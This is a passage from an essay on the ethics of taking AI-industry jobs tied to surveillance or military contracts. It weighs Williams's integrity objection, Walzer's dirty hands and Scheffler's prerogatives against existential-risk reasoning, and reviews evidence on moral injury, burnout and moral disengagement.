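Integrity in this sense doesn't show that anyone is right. The rival may have built his own life around chemical weapons, and he would lose just as much if someone made him stop. Nikhil Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against Williams in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, and has also argued that people who depend on one another ought to treat their own projects as dispensable. That seems too strong as a rule for every project, but few people, including me, would want a neighbour whose projects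 could never give way to their emergency. A narrower version of Williams's point still holds, which is that a person can't decide what to do by adding up everyone's preferences and leaving out what they believe to be wrong.

### How close is George to a safety researcher?

The safety researcher offered a job at the company that sells surveillance tools is like George in several ways. The company will carry on without her, somebody else will probably take the job, and that person may care less about the people under surveillance. She may also have children and rent to pay.

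But George's job is the weapons research itself. Apart from feeding his family, the only good he could do there is to work more slowly than his rival, so if he refuses, the work he hates speeds up. The researcher's stated purpose is to lower a different risk. Her refusal might leave the surveillance unchanged and slow down some safety research.

This makes her job easier to accept in one respect, because she can believe in what she does all day, but harder to defend in another. George could tell the people the weapons threaten that he took the job partly for their sake. She can't honestly say that to the dissidents unless she also has some influence over the contract. The government sales engineer is closer to George, especially if she takes the post to keep a more zealous colleague out of it.

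Integrity could even favour taking the researcher's job. If she has spent ten years trying to prevent extinction, turning down the best place to do that work may mean abandoning the commitment that matters most to her. If she also cares deeply about political freedom, two of her commitments conflict, and Williams offers no rule for choosing between them.

Jim's case gives her less support than it first seems. If he picks his victim at random, each captive's chance of survival rises from zero to 95%. The one he shoots would have died anyway, and they all want him to accept. The dissidents, by contrast, would mostly be safer without the surveillance system, and nobody has asked them. Jim also knows what will happen. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams limits his problem to choices where refusing would, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to something worse. He adds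 that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be. No safety researcher has evidence that strong about her own job.

### Regret without fault

Some people feel burdened by harm they caused through no fault of their own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) discusses Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child who suddenly runs into the road, though he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Williams still expects the driver to feel something like self-reproach, which Williams calls agent-regret. Sussman describes it as distress about the bad consequences of our acts when we are causally but not morally responsible for them.

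A bystander can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. His friends will rightly tell him that he did nothing wrong. Williams observed in his essay "Moral Luck" that we would still have doubts about a driver who agreed with them too readily.

An engineer who couldn't have known that her company's image software would guide missiles might feel this way. She isn't complicit, but it would be strange if she felt no more than someone who had only read about it in the newspaper. She might reasonably want to do something, such as tell investigators what she knows about the software's errors.

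Agent-regret is a poor reason for refusing a job in advance, though. Anyone who refused to risk it could never drive, practise medicine or publish a useful algorithm. The term also doesn't fit what an employee feels if she has read about the surveillance contract and stays. She is more like a driver who knows that the brakes are bad, and if she calls her feeling agent-regret, she may be understating her blame.

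### Right acts that leave guilt

In *Political Action* (1973), Michael Walzer considers people who know what they are doing. He imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the bombs will explode within 24 hours. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is wrong and has always said so, but he orders the man tortured to save the residents.

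Walzer thinks the politician does the right thing and also commits a moral crime. This is what he means by dirty hands. The politician is guilty and should know it, so he should feel more than sadness. Walzer contrasts him with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who is sad about killing in a just war but doesn't think it wrong.

Many utilitarians find this incoherent, since an act can't be both right and a crime. Some of them allow that guilt is useful because it makes people slow to break good rules. Walzer replies that people who accept this explanation will probably stop feeling guilty, because they no longer have any reason to think they are guilty. Perhaps the least mysterious defense of his view is that the prisoner has been wronged even if the order to torture was justified, which assumes that torture would work. The prisoner can complain of that wrong to the man who gave the order.

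If Walzer is right, a decent person should expect to feel guilty after doing the right thing at somebody else's expense, so "you will have to live with it" is not an objection to taking part in a harm. The employee could be right to take the job even if the angry commenter is correct about the sleepless nights.

Walzer does give people a reason to stay out of such jobs, since he thinks we probably have a right to avoid "those positions in which we might be forced to do terrible things". A politician gives up much of that right by running for office, because supporters are counting on him to get results. Williams treats this relationship with supporters as part of why dirty hands in politics is a separate problem. A safety researcher has no electorate, and few people have any claim on her to do terrible things on their behalf until she accepts the job. She can therefore decline it without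 letting anyone down as the politician would.

Walzer's other main example also offers an argument for joining. A good candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer wants him to make the deal, and wants him in particular to make it because he has scruples. People often say something similar about AI companies, that it is better for the person handling a contract to be someone who hates it. This is persuasive only if the scruples sometimes change the outcome. If the company signs every contract anyway, the employee feels terrible and the customer still gets the same product.

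Walzer distrusts what he calls the suffering servant, a leader who sends others to their deaths with a heavy heart and tells everyone how much he suffers for it. Such a leader decides his own penalty. Walzer prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which the assassins accept execution for what they have done. He likes the idea that a particular crime should have a particular penalty, though he admits that nobody can impose one on politicians.

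Nobody will impose one on an AI researcher either, but she could choose something that helps the victims. She could give up the shares she earned from the contract, pay for the legal defence of people the government has jailed, or testify about how the system worked. If she feels guilty but stays wealthy and does nothing for the dissidents, her guilt is weak evidence that she takes the wrong seriously.

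The risk of extinction could justify dirty hands if it amounted to what Walzer calls a "supreme emergency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that he developed the idea of dirty hands under this name in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). His example was Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few other ways to fight back. He thought this justification had expired long before the raid on Dresden. Extinction is certainly bad enough to count, and someone who shares Hubinger's estimate may think it is close enough too. But a supreme emergency also requires that there be no other way, and hardly anyone can say that about working for one particular company with one particular customer.

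### Clean hands at other people's expense

If George refuses, his children go on suffering and the weapons research speeds up, though he can feel innocent. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. Critics call such refusals self-indulgent, and they could say the same of a researcher who gives up useful safety work because her employer's contracts disgust her.

Williams thinks the charge of self-indulgence fits people who care more about their image of themselves than about anyone else. A man who does something reckless because he loves Isolde is not self-indulgent, but one who does it because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan is. Similarly, a researcher may refuse a job because of what will happen to the dissidents, or because she enjoys being the kind of person who refuses.

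Williams points out that saying "not through me" doesn't express a motive, and that the motive behind it may be fear of contamination, pride or hatred of cruelty. He also denies that integrity is a motive. People show integrity by acting on what they care about, so someone whose only reason for refusing is "my integrity" has either described her reason badly or started thinking about herself instead of the people her choice affects.

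The same charge can apply to people who accept. Williams describes a man who abandons someone who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare, because he likes to see himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A researcher who joins the surveillance company because she is proud of being tough enough for hard choices is no better. Such motives are hard to tell apart, even in oneself. Williams does think it counts for something if a person sacrifices a lot. Turner resigned from Google without another job, which makes vanity less likely but doesn't rule it out. A researcher gives less proof of her motives if she refuses one offer while holding another at the same salary, or if she makes a painful compromise and becomes rich.

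A refusal can come from good motives and still give the victims too little weight. This seems decisive in Jim's case, because nineteen lives matter more than his horror at killing and the captives have told him what they want. Williams remarks that they have no interest in Jim's integrity, though George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity.

The argument has less force against the researcher. The dissidents lose nothing if she refuses, and may gain a little. A critic who says she is neglecting the victims must mean the people who would die in an extinction. Their combined claim is enormous, but her effect on their chances is tiny and uncertain. The critic has a much stronger case against an engineer who has been getting names removed from the government's list and quits to feel clean, because she leaves people she knows she can protect.

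Another difficulty is that people tend to feel guilty about the harm they can picture, which may not be the worst harm they do. A sales engineer who once met a dissident may be miserable over a single arrest, while a product engineer whose improvements led to fifty arrests may feel nothing. Nobody will meet the person who would have lived if some safety result had arrived a year earlier. So guilt can push someone to refuse a job she should take, and a lack of guilt can let her stay in one she should leave.

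Walzer describes how armies sometimes load some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that each soldier can hope he killed nobody. If the execution is just, Walzer welcomes this, because it spares innocent soldiers some guilt. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and the blanks still comfort him, he can't take that belief very seriously.

Classified contracts put AI employees in much the same position as those soldiers. If an employee feels untroubled only because she can't find out what her work did, her peace of mind is no evidence that the work is acceptable. A newspaper photograph of a victim wouldn't make the work any worse, although seeing it might make her think properly about the work for the first time.

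Williams was not very troubled by this, because he thought that people often do well to respond to whoever is in front of them and that philosophers overrate the view from eternity. That fits Jim's case, since the captain is waiting for his answer. But someone with a job offer usually has weeks to work out what her feelings are responding to. Williams similarly advised trying to understand such reactions before discounting them or adding them to a total.

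### How much room for one's own commitments?

Even if the job would do more good than harm, taking it may not be a duty. Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own projects and interests more weight than an impartial observer would. Put simply, a person may decline to do what is best if others would lose no more than some multiple, *M*, of what she would lose by doing it.

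Suppose that guilt over the surveillance would be as bad for the researcher as losing five years of healthy life. On the earlier figures, if only people alive today count, the job saves 80 lives and causes 10 deaths. At 40 years per life, other people lose 2,800 years of life if she refuses, so she may refuse only if *M* is at least 560. That is high but perhaps not absurd, given how much most people spend on themselves when a few thousand dollars could save a child from malaria. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count, refusing means losing 100 million lives, and *M* would have to be about 800 million.

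With a multiplier that large, morality would demand nothing, but with a smaller one, the same reasoning would forbid her to take a holiday. Anyone who accepts the huge numbers must therefore either give up Scheffler's permission or limit what morality can require of one person, however much is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill seem to want some limit, since they say that people ought to do what is best for the far future when the sacrifice is comparatively small. Whether this limits anything depends on what they compare the sacrifice with, because every sacrifice is small compared with 10¹⁶ lives.

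Scheffler's permission also covers only what people may refuse to do. He doubted that anyone had found a good justification for constraints against doing harm. Shelly Kagan objected that without such constraints, a permission to favour one's own projects would let people harm others to advance them. The permission therefore needs constraints, or a researcher who cares passionately about AI safety could give it extra weight when deciding whether to help jail dissidents.

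Peter Railton tried to make room for commitment while still holding that results are what matter. *The Alienation Objection* describes the "sophisticated consequentialist" from Railton (1984), *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. Such a person is committed to a life that does good but isn't especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. Railton's example is Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is unhappy and he loves her, though giving the fare to charity would do more good. Juan doesn't calculate before each visit, but he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible.

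A firm refusal to assist political repression could be that kind of commitment, because even a consequentialist has practical reasons to keep firm rules. Railton accepts that someone with the best possible character will sometimes fail to do the best act. Williams thinks this puts a utilitarian under great strain, because she must be glad that people sometimes give the wrong answer when they ask what is right. The strain seems bearable, since patients benefit from doctors who won't lie to them, even if a lie would occasionally have been kinder.

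Railton's kind of commitment protects the researcher from daily temptation and from a persuasive manager, but not from the largest estimates of what is at stake. If she becomes convinced that her refusal will lead to 100 million more deaths in expectation, she will think the commitment is indefensible and drop it.

### What "I could not live with it" can mean

The words may mean that the job is wrong. Williams thinks that people often experience moral feelings as signs of what they believe to be right and wrong, not merely as unpleasant sensations. The researcher should trust the sign less the more often it misleads her. Suppose she first puts the chance that the job is wrong at 30%, and would dread eight in ten wrongful jobs but also four in ten acceptable ones. Dreading this job should then raise her estimate to about 46%. If she would dread only one in ten acceptable jobs, her estimate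 should rise to about 77%. If she would dread any job she can picture, whether the job is wrong or acceptable, her estimate should stay at 30%.

She can do better by looking for the reasons behind the dread. Walzer says that if the candidate merely feels unclean at the thought of the corrupt deal, his reluctance "isn't very interesting". But the candidate may know that supporters trusted him not to make such deals, suspect that he wants the office for himself, or fear that the deal will stop him from achieving what he ran for. The researcher can check whether she has similar reasons. Perhaps colleagues joined the company because she had signed a pledge, or perhaps the salary is influencing her.

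If she finds a moral constraint behind her dread, the number of future lives at stake doesn't make the dread less reliable as evidence. The stakes matter when she then decides whether they are high and certain enough to pass the threshold for overriding the constraint. If she finds only distaste for the company's clients, a real chance of reducing existential risk should outweigh it.

Someone else may mean that the job would make her miserable. Williams argues that a strict utilitarian should ignore this misery if it comes from a mistaken belief that the act was wrong. Otherwise, he says, the utilitarian would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the mere presence of a harmless minority, and might end up expelling the minority. But one can count the researcher's pain without accepting that result, because she isn't asking anyone to suffer for it. Her misery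 would harm her and her family. That harm is small compared with extinction, but it can decide between two jobs that do about equal good, and it may be enough to make refusing permissible if there is a limit on what morality can demand.

The words can also be a prediction that she would stop working well, or stop working on safety altogether. The burden can then be measured in the same units as the benefit. Suppose that two years in the job would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and that she would otherwise do ten more years of equally useful work elsewhere, worth 5 in 100 million. If the job adds a 20% chance that she leaves the field straight afterwards, the expected loss cancels the benefit, whether one counts 8 billion lives or 10¹⁶. Whether guilt has such effects is a question for psychologists.

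Williams noticed that if the researcher is convinced that taking the job is right, it is unclear why she should predict that having taken it will cripple her. Walzer would answer that she can be right and still guilty. But she may also be less convinced than she says, in which case her prediction is a reason to re-examine whether she should take the job.

She also has to decide whether to treat her future behaviour as fixed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) discussed Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but will never write the review if he agrees to do it. They thought he should decline, although he could accept and write it. On this view, a researcher who would burn out should turn the job down, even if a tougher person in her place should take it. Other philosophers object that this lets people escape their duties by predicting that they will fail.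 The objection is a good one if she could avoid burning out by changing teams or taking three months off and hasn't considered either.

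## Does a burdened conscience weaken safety work?

Helping with a grave harm probably wears some people down, but nobody seems to have measured this among AI staff. The angry commenter in the Palantir thread predicted that people who helped with such a harm might have no motivation left to work on existential risk. The closest evidence comes from nurses and soldiers. Among health workers, moral burden is moderately linked to burnout and apparently less strongly linked to plans to quit. Very little of this research is about people who give up on a cause as well as an employer.

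An employee might instead stop feeling the burden on her conscience, stay for twenty years and become a worse judge of what her company does. 80,000 Hours expects harmful work to reduce motivation and weaken character, but gives no data for either prediction.

### Moral injury and moral distress

The usual definition of moral injury comes from a 2009 paper on war veterans by the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues. They defined it as the lasting harm that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent or witness acts that violate their deepest moral beliefs. *Assessment of Moral Injury in Veterans and Active Duty Military Personnel* (Koenig, Youssef and Pearce, 2019) lists the feelings that go with it, including guilt, shame, self-condemnation and a loss of trust and meaning.

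Moral distress is an older idea from nursing. The philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term for cases in which someone knows the right thing to do but their institution makes doing it nearly impossible. A nurse might feel it when a hospital keeps ordering painful treatment that can no longer help a dying patient.

Either could affect someone at an AI company. A sales engineer on a government contract might suffer a moral injury if she learns that her system led the police to a strike organiser who then died in custody. A safety researcher who thinks the contract is wrong but has no say over it is in a position closer to the nurse's.

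Litz's definition of moral injury includes failing to prevent a wrong, so someone who turned down useful safety work and later watched an AI disaster unfold could suffer it too.

### What studies of nurses and soldiers found

*Moral injury and mental health among health-care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) pooled 33 studies of 31,849 people in 13 countries. Workers with more moral injury also had more burnout, depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

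The figure for moral distress is similar. Orgambídez, Borrego and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Distress and Emotional Exhaustion in Healthcare Professionals*, combined 14 studies of 2,425 people and found a correlation of 0.33 with emotional exhaustion, the core symptom of burnout. They call this strong, but it means that moral distress accounts for only about 11% of the variation in exhaustion.

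The link between moral distress and quitting looks weaker. Among Chinese intensive-care nurses, burnout correlated at 0.32 with moral distress and 0.48 with the intention to leave, according to *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*. If moral distress affected plans to leave only by causing burnout, those figures would imply a correlation of about 0.15 between distress and the intention to leave. This estimate is rough at best, because results varied widely across the studies behind the 0.48 figure. Distress may also affect plans to leave more directly. In *Moral Distress, Burnout, Turnover Intention, and Coping Strategies among Korean Nurses*, burnout explained part of the link between distress and plans to leave, but a smaller direct association remained.

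*Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* studied 183 dietitians. The 34 who were considering leaving their jobs had a median moral distress score of 120 out of 432, compared with 62 for the rest. By the study's estimate, a gap of that size is associated with about 2.5 times the odds of considering leaving.

But people who consider leaving don't always leave, and a dietitian who changes hospitals is still a dietitian. *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia* defines the intention to leave as a plan to give up a position, a unit or the whole profession. Which of these a person leaves is crucial for safety work, because a researcher who moves from Google to an outside evaluator may lose a few months of work, while one who gives up on AI safety loses all the work she would have done in the rest of her career.

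Most of this research also can't establish causes. A short-staffed ward can both exhaust nurses and make them give bad care, and exhausted people may be quicker to see their work as wrong. Only one of the 14 studies that Orgambídez and colleagues combined followed people over time. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* covered 88 studies, of which 77 measured people at a single point in time and only 10 had a low risk of bias. The 77 articles reviewed in *Registered Nurses' and nursing students' perspectives on moral distress and its effects* (Watts, Sydor and colleagues, 2023) mostly reported correlations in samples of people who were easy to recruit.

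Severe moral injury seems to be rare. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 491 Swedish veterans reported an event that might have caused moral injury, and only seven showed signs of it. All seven had also lived through a traumatic event. None of the 125 whose experience was morally troubling but not traumatic showed signs, although in a group that small the true rate could still be about 2%. AI staff would nearly always be in that last group because they don't face combat.

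Moral injury can have terrible consequences for the few people it affects. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* surveyed 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders, 6% of whom probably had a moral injury. That group had more than three times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts compared with the other participants, even after adjusting for other mental health problems. An employer who asks staff to do work they find abhorrent should take this risk seriously even if it never affects the research.

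### Does distance protect people?

Nurses and soldiers act on people in front of them, while programmers usually don't. Drone crews fall in between, because they may kill from a base thousands of kilometres away. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* reports that these crews develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) about as often as some combat troops, and sometimes more often. One large study of US Army drone operators found PTSD in 8.2% within 24 months, although rates vary widely between studies.

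Physical distance doesn't reliably protect people from PTSD. But drone operators see the strike, and many have vivid flashbacks to the footage, whereas a researcher who makes a language model more accurate sees neither the target nor the strike. Under a classified contract, she may never learn that a strike happened. PTSD also differs from moral injury, though the two often occur together.

In the pandemic review, moral injury surprisingly had a weaker link to depression and anxiety in samples where more of the staff cared directly for COVID patients. Perhaps people who could see themselves helping found their moral injury easier to bear. If so, an aid worker or an evaluator who catches a dangerous flaw might cope better than a safety researcher who never finds out whether her work mattered. This is only a guess, since the review compared whole samples, not individuals.

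### What surveys of AI staff measure

Research on technology workers is thinner, and none of the studies cited here measures people's sense of complicity and then tracks their work. The closest is *It's about power* (2023), for which David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. Some engineers worried about military uses and surveillance, but insecure jobs and company incentives often stopped them from acting on their concerns. This is moral distress in Jameton's sense, though the study didn't test whether it made anyone less productive.

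*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that companies neglect the mental health of red-teamers, the testers who pose as malicious users to find out what harmful material a model will produce. Their strain comes from imitating wrongdoers, so a red-teamer could find the strain unbearable even at a company with no military customers.

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. He told 80,000 Hours that 59% reported burnout and 56% guilt, and that 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges of the work. Just over half said these challenges made them at least moderately less effective. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

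The 56% figure doesn't show what people felt guilty about, so it isn't by itself evidence for the commenter's prediction. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, described the worry that every hour spent on board games or on holiday is an hour not spent reducing existential risk. Guilt over resting makes people work more, so it is almost the opposite of guilt over an employer's contracts.

Hazell (2026), in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, thinks the rates are high even allowing for self-selection among respondents. One commenter doubted that the subject matter was to blame and suggested that long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs could explain much of the problem. The commenter cited a survey in which 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over their mental health. Another reader objected that AI safety has far more money than academia.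 The first commenter replied that many people in the field live from one short fellowship to the next, with even less security than postdocs.

If the sceptic is right, a safety researcher with a troubled conscience may still burn out, but a permanent contract and a decent manager would do more to prevent it than a change in her employer's customers. Guilt could also add to the strain of the work itself, because a researcher who already sleeps badly from expecting a catastrophe has less strength to cope with guilt about her employer.

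*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a newcomer who was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out within a summer and returned to a more conventional path. Workload didn't seem to be the only cause, since colleagues and housemates also talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. An experienced programme manager suggested that burnout can be high even without the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. These are anecdotes, but they show how someone can lose the will to do safety work without having done anything she thinks is wrong.

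### When people stop feeling it

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off their usual standards. They may tell themselves that a harm serves a higher purpose, that someone else is responsible, that others do worse, or that the victims deserve it. In a 1975 experiment, he and two colleagues asked volunteers to punish a team's bad decisions with what they thought were electric shocks. The volunteers chose stronger shocks if they had overheard someone describe the team in degrading terms, or if they believed the team would receive the average of several people's choices, so that no single person set the level. The study was small by modern standards.

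Similarly, employees of an AI company can easily think that extinction matters more, that an elected government makes the decisions, that a competitor would be less careful, and that thousands of people built the model. Some of these thoughts may be true. Whether an employee reasoned honestly or deceived herself doesn't determine whether her conclusion is correct, so showing that a belief is convenient doesn't refute it.

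Other experiments test whether small wrongs lead to larger ones. The most famous is Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which volunteers believed they were shocking a stranger in steps of 15 volts. Of 40 men, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Jerry Burger repeated a milder version in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 28 of his 40 volunteers were ready to go further. The basic finding has held up fairly well, but neither study shows that the small steps made people obey, because neither had a comparison group that started at the highest voltage.

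David Welsh and colleagues did include such a comparison in *The slippery slope* (2015). In one experiment, people could earn money by overstating how many problems they had solved. The reward for cheating grew over three rounds for one group, while the other group had nothing to gain by cheating until the last round. In that round the reward was the same for both groups, and cheating was about twice as common in the group whose reward had grown gradually.

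*The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), by Neil Garrett and colleagues, describes an experiment in which eighty volunteers advised a partner on how many pennies were in a jar. In some rounds, they could profit by misleading the partner. Their lies grew over time when they themselves profited, but not when only the partner did. In the 25 volunteers whose brains the researchers scanned, activity in a region that responds to emotion fell as the lies grew. If the result carries over to jobs, someone who breaks a rule purely for humanity's sake may be less likely to go on to worse violations than someone who is also paid for the work, as nearly everyone at an AI company is.

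These two experiments are suggestive but shouldn't carry much weight. A well-known finding from the same line of research, that recalling the Ten Commandments makes people cheat less, did not replicate when 25 laboratories tested it on 5,786 people in 2018. Lying about pennies for half an hour is also very different from working at a company for years.

Still, some people in AI do face the choice gradually. Someone who joined Google in 2019, when its principles ruled out weapons, and stayed after it dropped that rule in 2025 and made its Pentagon deal in 2026, has accepted in stages what she might have refused as a single offer. A fair check is whether she would apply for the same job today.

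### Pay, shares and friends

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published a test of how having a stake changes the way people read evidence. They gave pairs of students the file of a lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When the students learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Students who already had a side when they read the file tended to find that the facts favoured it.

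An employee who reads about her company's surveillance contract after joining is like the students who already knew their side. The students had little money at stake, and it is unclear how much the bias grows with larger sums. If, before signing, a candidate writes down which uses would make her leave, she at least thinks about them while the evidence can still look bad to her.

Shares also discourage people from leaving. If an employee has $2 million in shares that become hers evenly over four years, she gives up $1 million by leaving after two years. That reduces the number of people who quit because their work troubles them, so a company can have low turnover and still have staff who think they are doing something terrible. Some of them will stay troubled. Others may find it easier to change their opinion of the contract than to give up the money.

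Loyalty is harder to measure. The essay on newcomers to AI safety admits, with unusual frankness, that one summer among people in the field changed which career choices seemed reasonable to its author. A colleague had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of people nearby so thoroughly that someone else could tell whom he was copying. None of this need be sinister, but when everyone at lunch treats a military contract as normal, an employee is less likely to notice that her own view has changed.

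If a dulled conscience harms safety work, it probably does so by impairing judgement. Hubinger's stress-testing team has to tell Anthropic when it may be making a safety mistake. Someone who has spent three years giving the company the benefit of the doubt about its customers may do the same with an alarming test result. This seems to me no more than a plausible worry, because the experiments on cheating don't test whether people who excuse one kind of wrong become worse at spotting another. A researcher might be biased about Palantir and still be rigorous about deceptive models.

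### What people have said about leaving

Alexander Turner's account comes closest to directly confirming the commenter's prediction. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that after Google signed its Pentagon deal, "I just couldn't do any more work". The next time he went to the office, it felt like an old school where he no longer belonged.

But he lost the ability to work for Google specifically. He had been thinking about leaving since February, partly because he might do better safety work elsewhere, and he believes he would have stayed only a few more months without the deal. He was still unemployed when he wrote the essay, having declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so the field did lose some of his time. In the same essay he explains at length how the deal could make a catastrophe more likely, so he evidently still cared about existential risk.

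His case also shows that moral feeling can give people energy. He kept a recurring reminder on his phone that showed him a picture of Alex Pretti, one of the two people Homeland Security officers had shot. He says his anger led him to write to executives he would never normally have approached. But that energy went into the campaign over contracts, and it isn't clear that any was left for research.

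The two best-known departures from Anthropic in 2026 are weaker evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on whether AI could help terrorists make bioweapons, resigned in February, warning that the world was in peril. Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, quotes him as saying that the danger came "from a whole series of interconnected crises" and not only from AI or bioweapons. He hoped to take a poetry degree and practise "courageous speech". In the passages Griffin quotes, Sharma sounds more drawn to a new calling than worn out by guilt over a customer. But he did leave technical safety work, at least for a time, which is the kind of loss the commenter feared, whatever its cause.

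Jacob Coxon's reason for resigning nearly reverses the prediction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left in September because he thought both companies were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. His concern about existential risk made him stop contributing to it. He wasn't a safety researcher, so by his own reasoning his departure should have slowed the dangerous work very slightly.

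Coxon also asked researchers at the companies "to consider what the next few years will actually feel like", and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". This appeals to their conscience, but the burden is a share of the responsibility for a possible extinction. People who feel it have a reason to move from building models to making them safer, or to campaign from outside the companies.

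Other people with the same fears have stayed. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development. So believing that their industry may kill everyone doesn't by itself make people quit, and having a smaller share in a smaller harm probably doesn't always make them quit either.

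These accounts can't show how common such reactions are. People who resign in distress write essays and talk to reporters, while people who feel fine at work rarely publish an explanation, and those who feel terrible but stay have good reasons to keep quiet. A survey inside a company would undercount these reactions because it would miss people who had already left. If 30 of 100 employees are troubled and half of those leave each year while everyone else stays, then after two years only about 8 of the remaining 78 are troubled. Staff would appear to have made peace with the contract, even if nobody had changed their mind.

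Leaving can also be hard on a safety researcher. She may miss her colleagues and lose access to the models she was studying. If something later goes wrong in the area she used to cover, she may blame herself for having left. A researcher who expects to feel guilty about staying therefore has reason to consider how guilty she would feel about leaving.

### What a higher chance of quitting could cost

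The numbers in this example are invented. A safety researcher saves an expected 40 lives per year of work, counting only people alive today, which is the same rate as in the earlier example. At the end of each year, she has a fixed chance, *q*, of leaving safety work for good. She is certain to work the first year, has a 1 − *q* chance of working the second, a (1 − *q*)² chance of working the third, and so on. Over *n* years, the expected number of years she works is (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)/*q*.

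*q* is 5% at a harmless employer, and guilt doubles it to 10% at the company with the surveillance contract. The middle row of the table covers the case where half of the extra people who quit carry on with equally useful safety work elsewhere.

| Yearly chance of giving up safety work | Expected years of work out of 5 | Expected years of work out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| 7.5% | 4.3 | 10.5 |
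| 10% | 4.1 | 8.8 |

Over twenty years, the doubled chance of quitting reduces her expected work by about four years, or 160 lives. The company job would have to be 46% more useful per year than the harmless one to make up for that. Over five years, she loses less than half a year, or 17 lives, and the company job would need to be only about 10% more useful. So a researcher who expects superintelligence within five years has much less reason to worry about burning out than one who expects to be needed for decades. Counting future lives as well would multiply the gains and losses equally, so these percentages would not change.

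Doubling is probably too pessimistic for someone who never meets a customer. It could be too optimistic for a sales engineer who sees the arrests, but she may not be doing any safety work for the field to lose.

Suppose a researcher stops feeling guilty and her chance of quitting stays at 5% a year, but her judgement gets worse and each year of her work is worth 10% less. Over five years, she loses almost exactly as much good work as she would if her chance of quitting had doubled. Over twenty years, she still does the equivalent of about 11.5 good years, compared with 8.8 for a colleague whose guilt doubles her chance of quitting. This assumes the damage is spread evenly over her work. If she misjudges the one test result that should have stopped a dangerous release, she could do more harm than all her other work did good.
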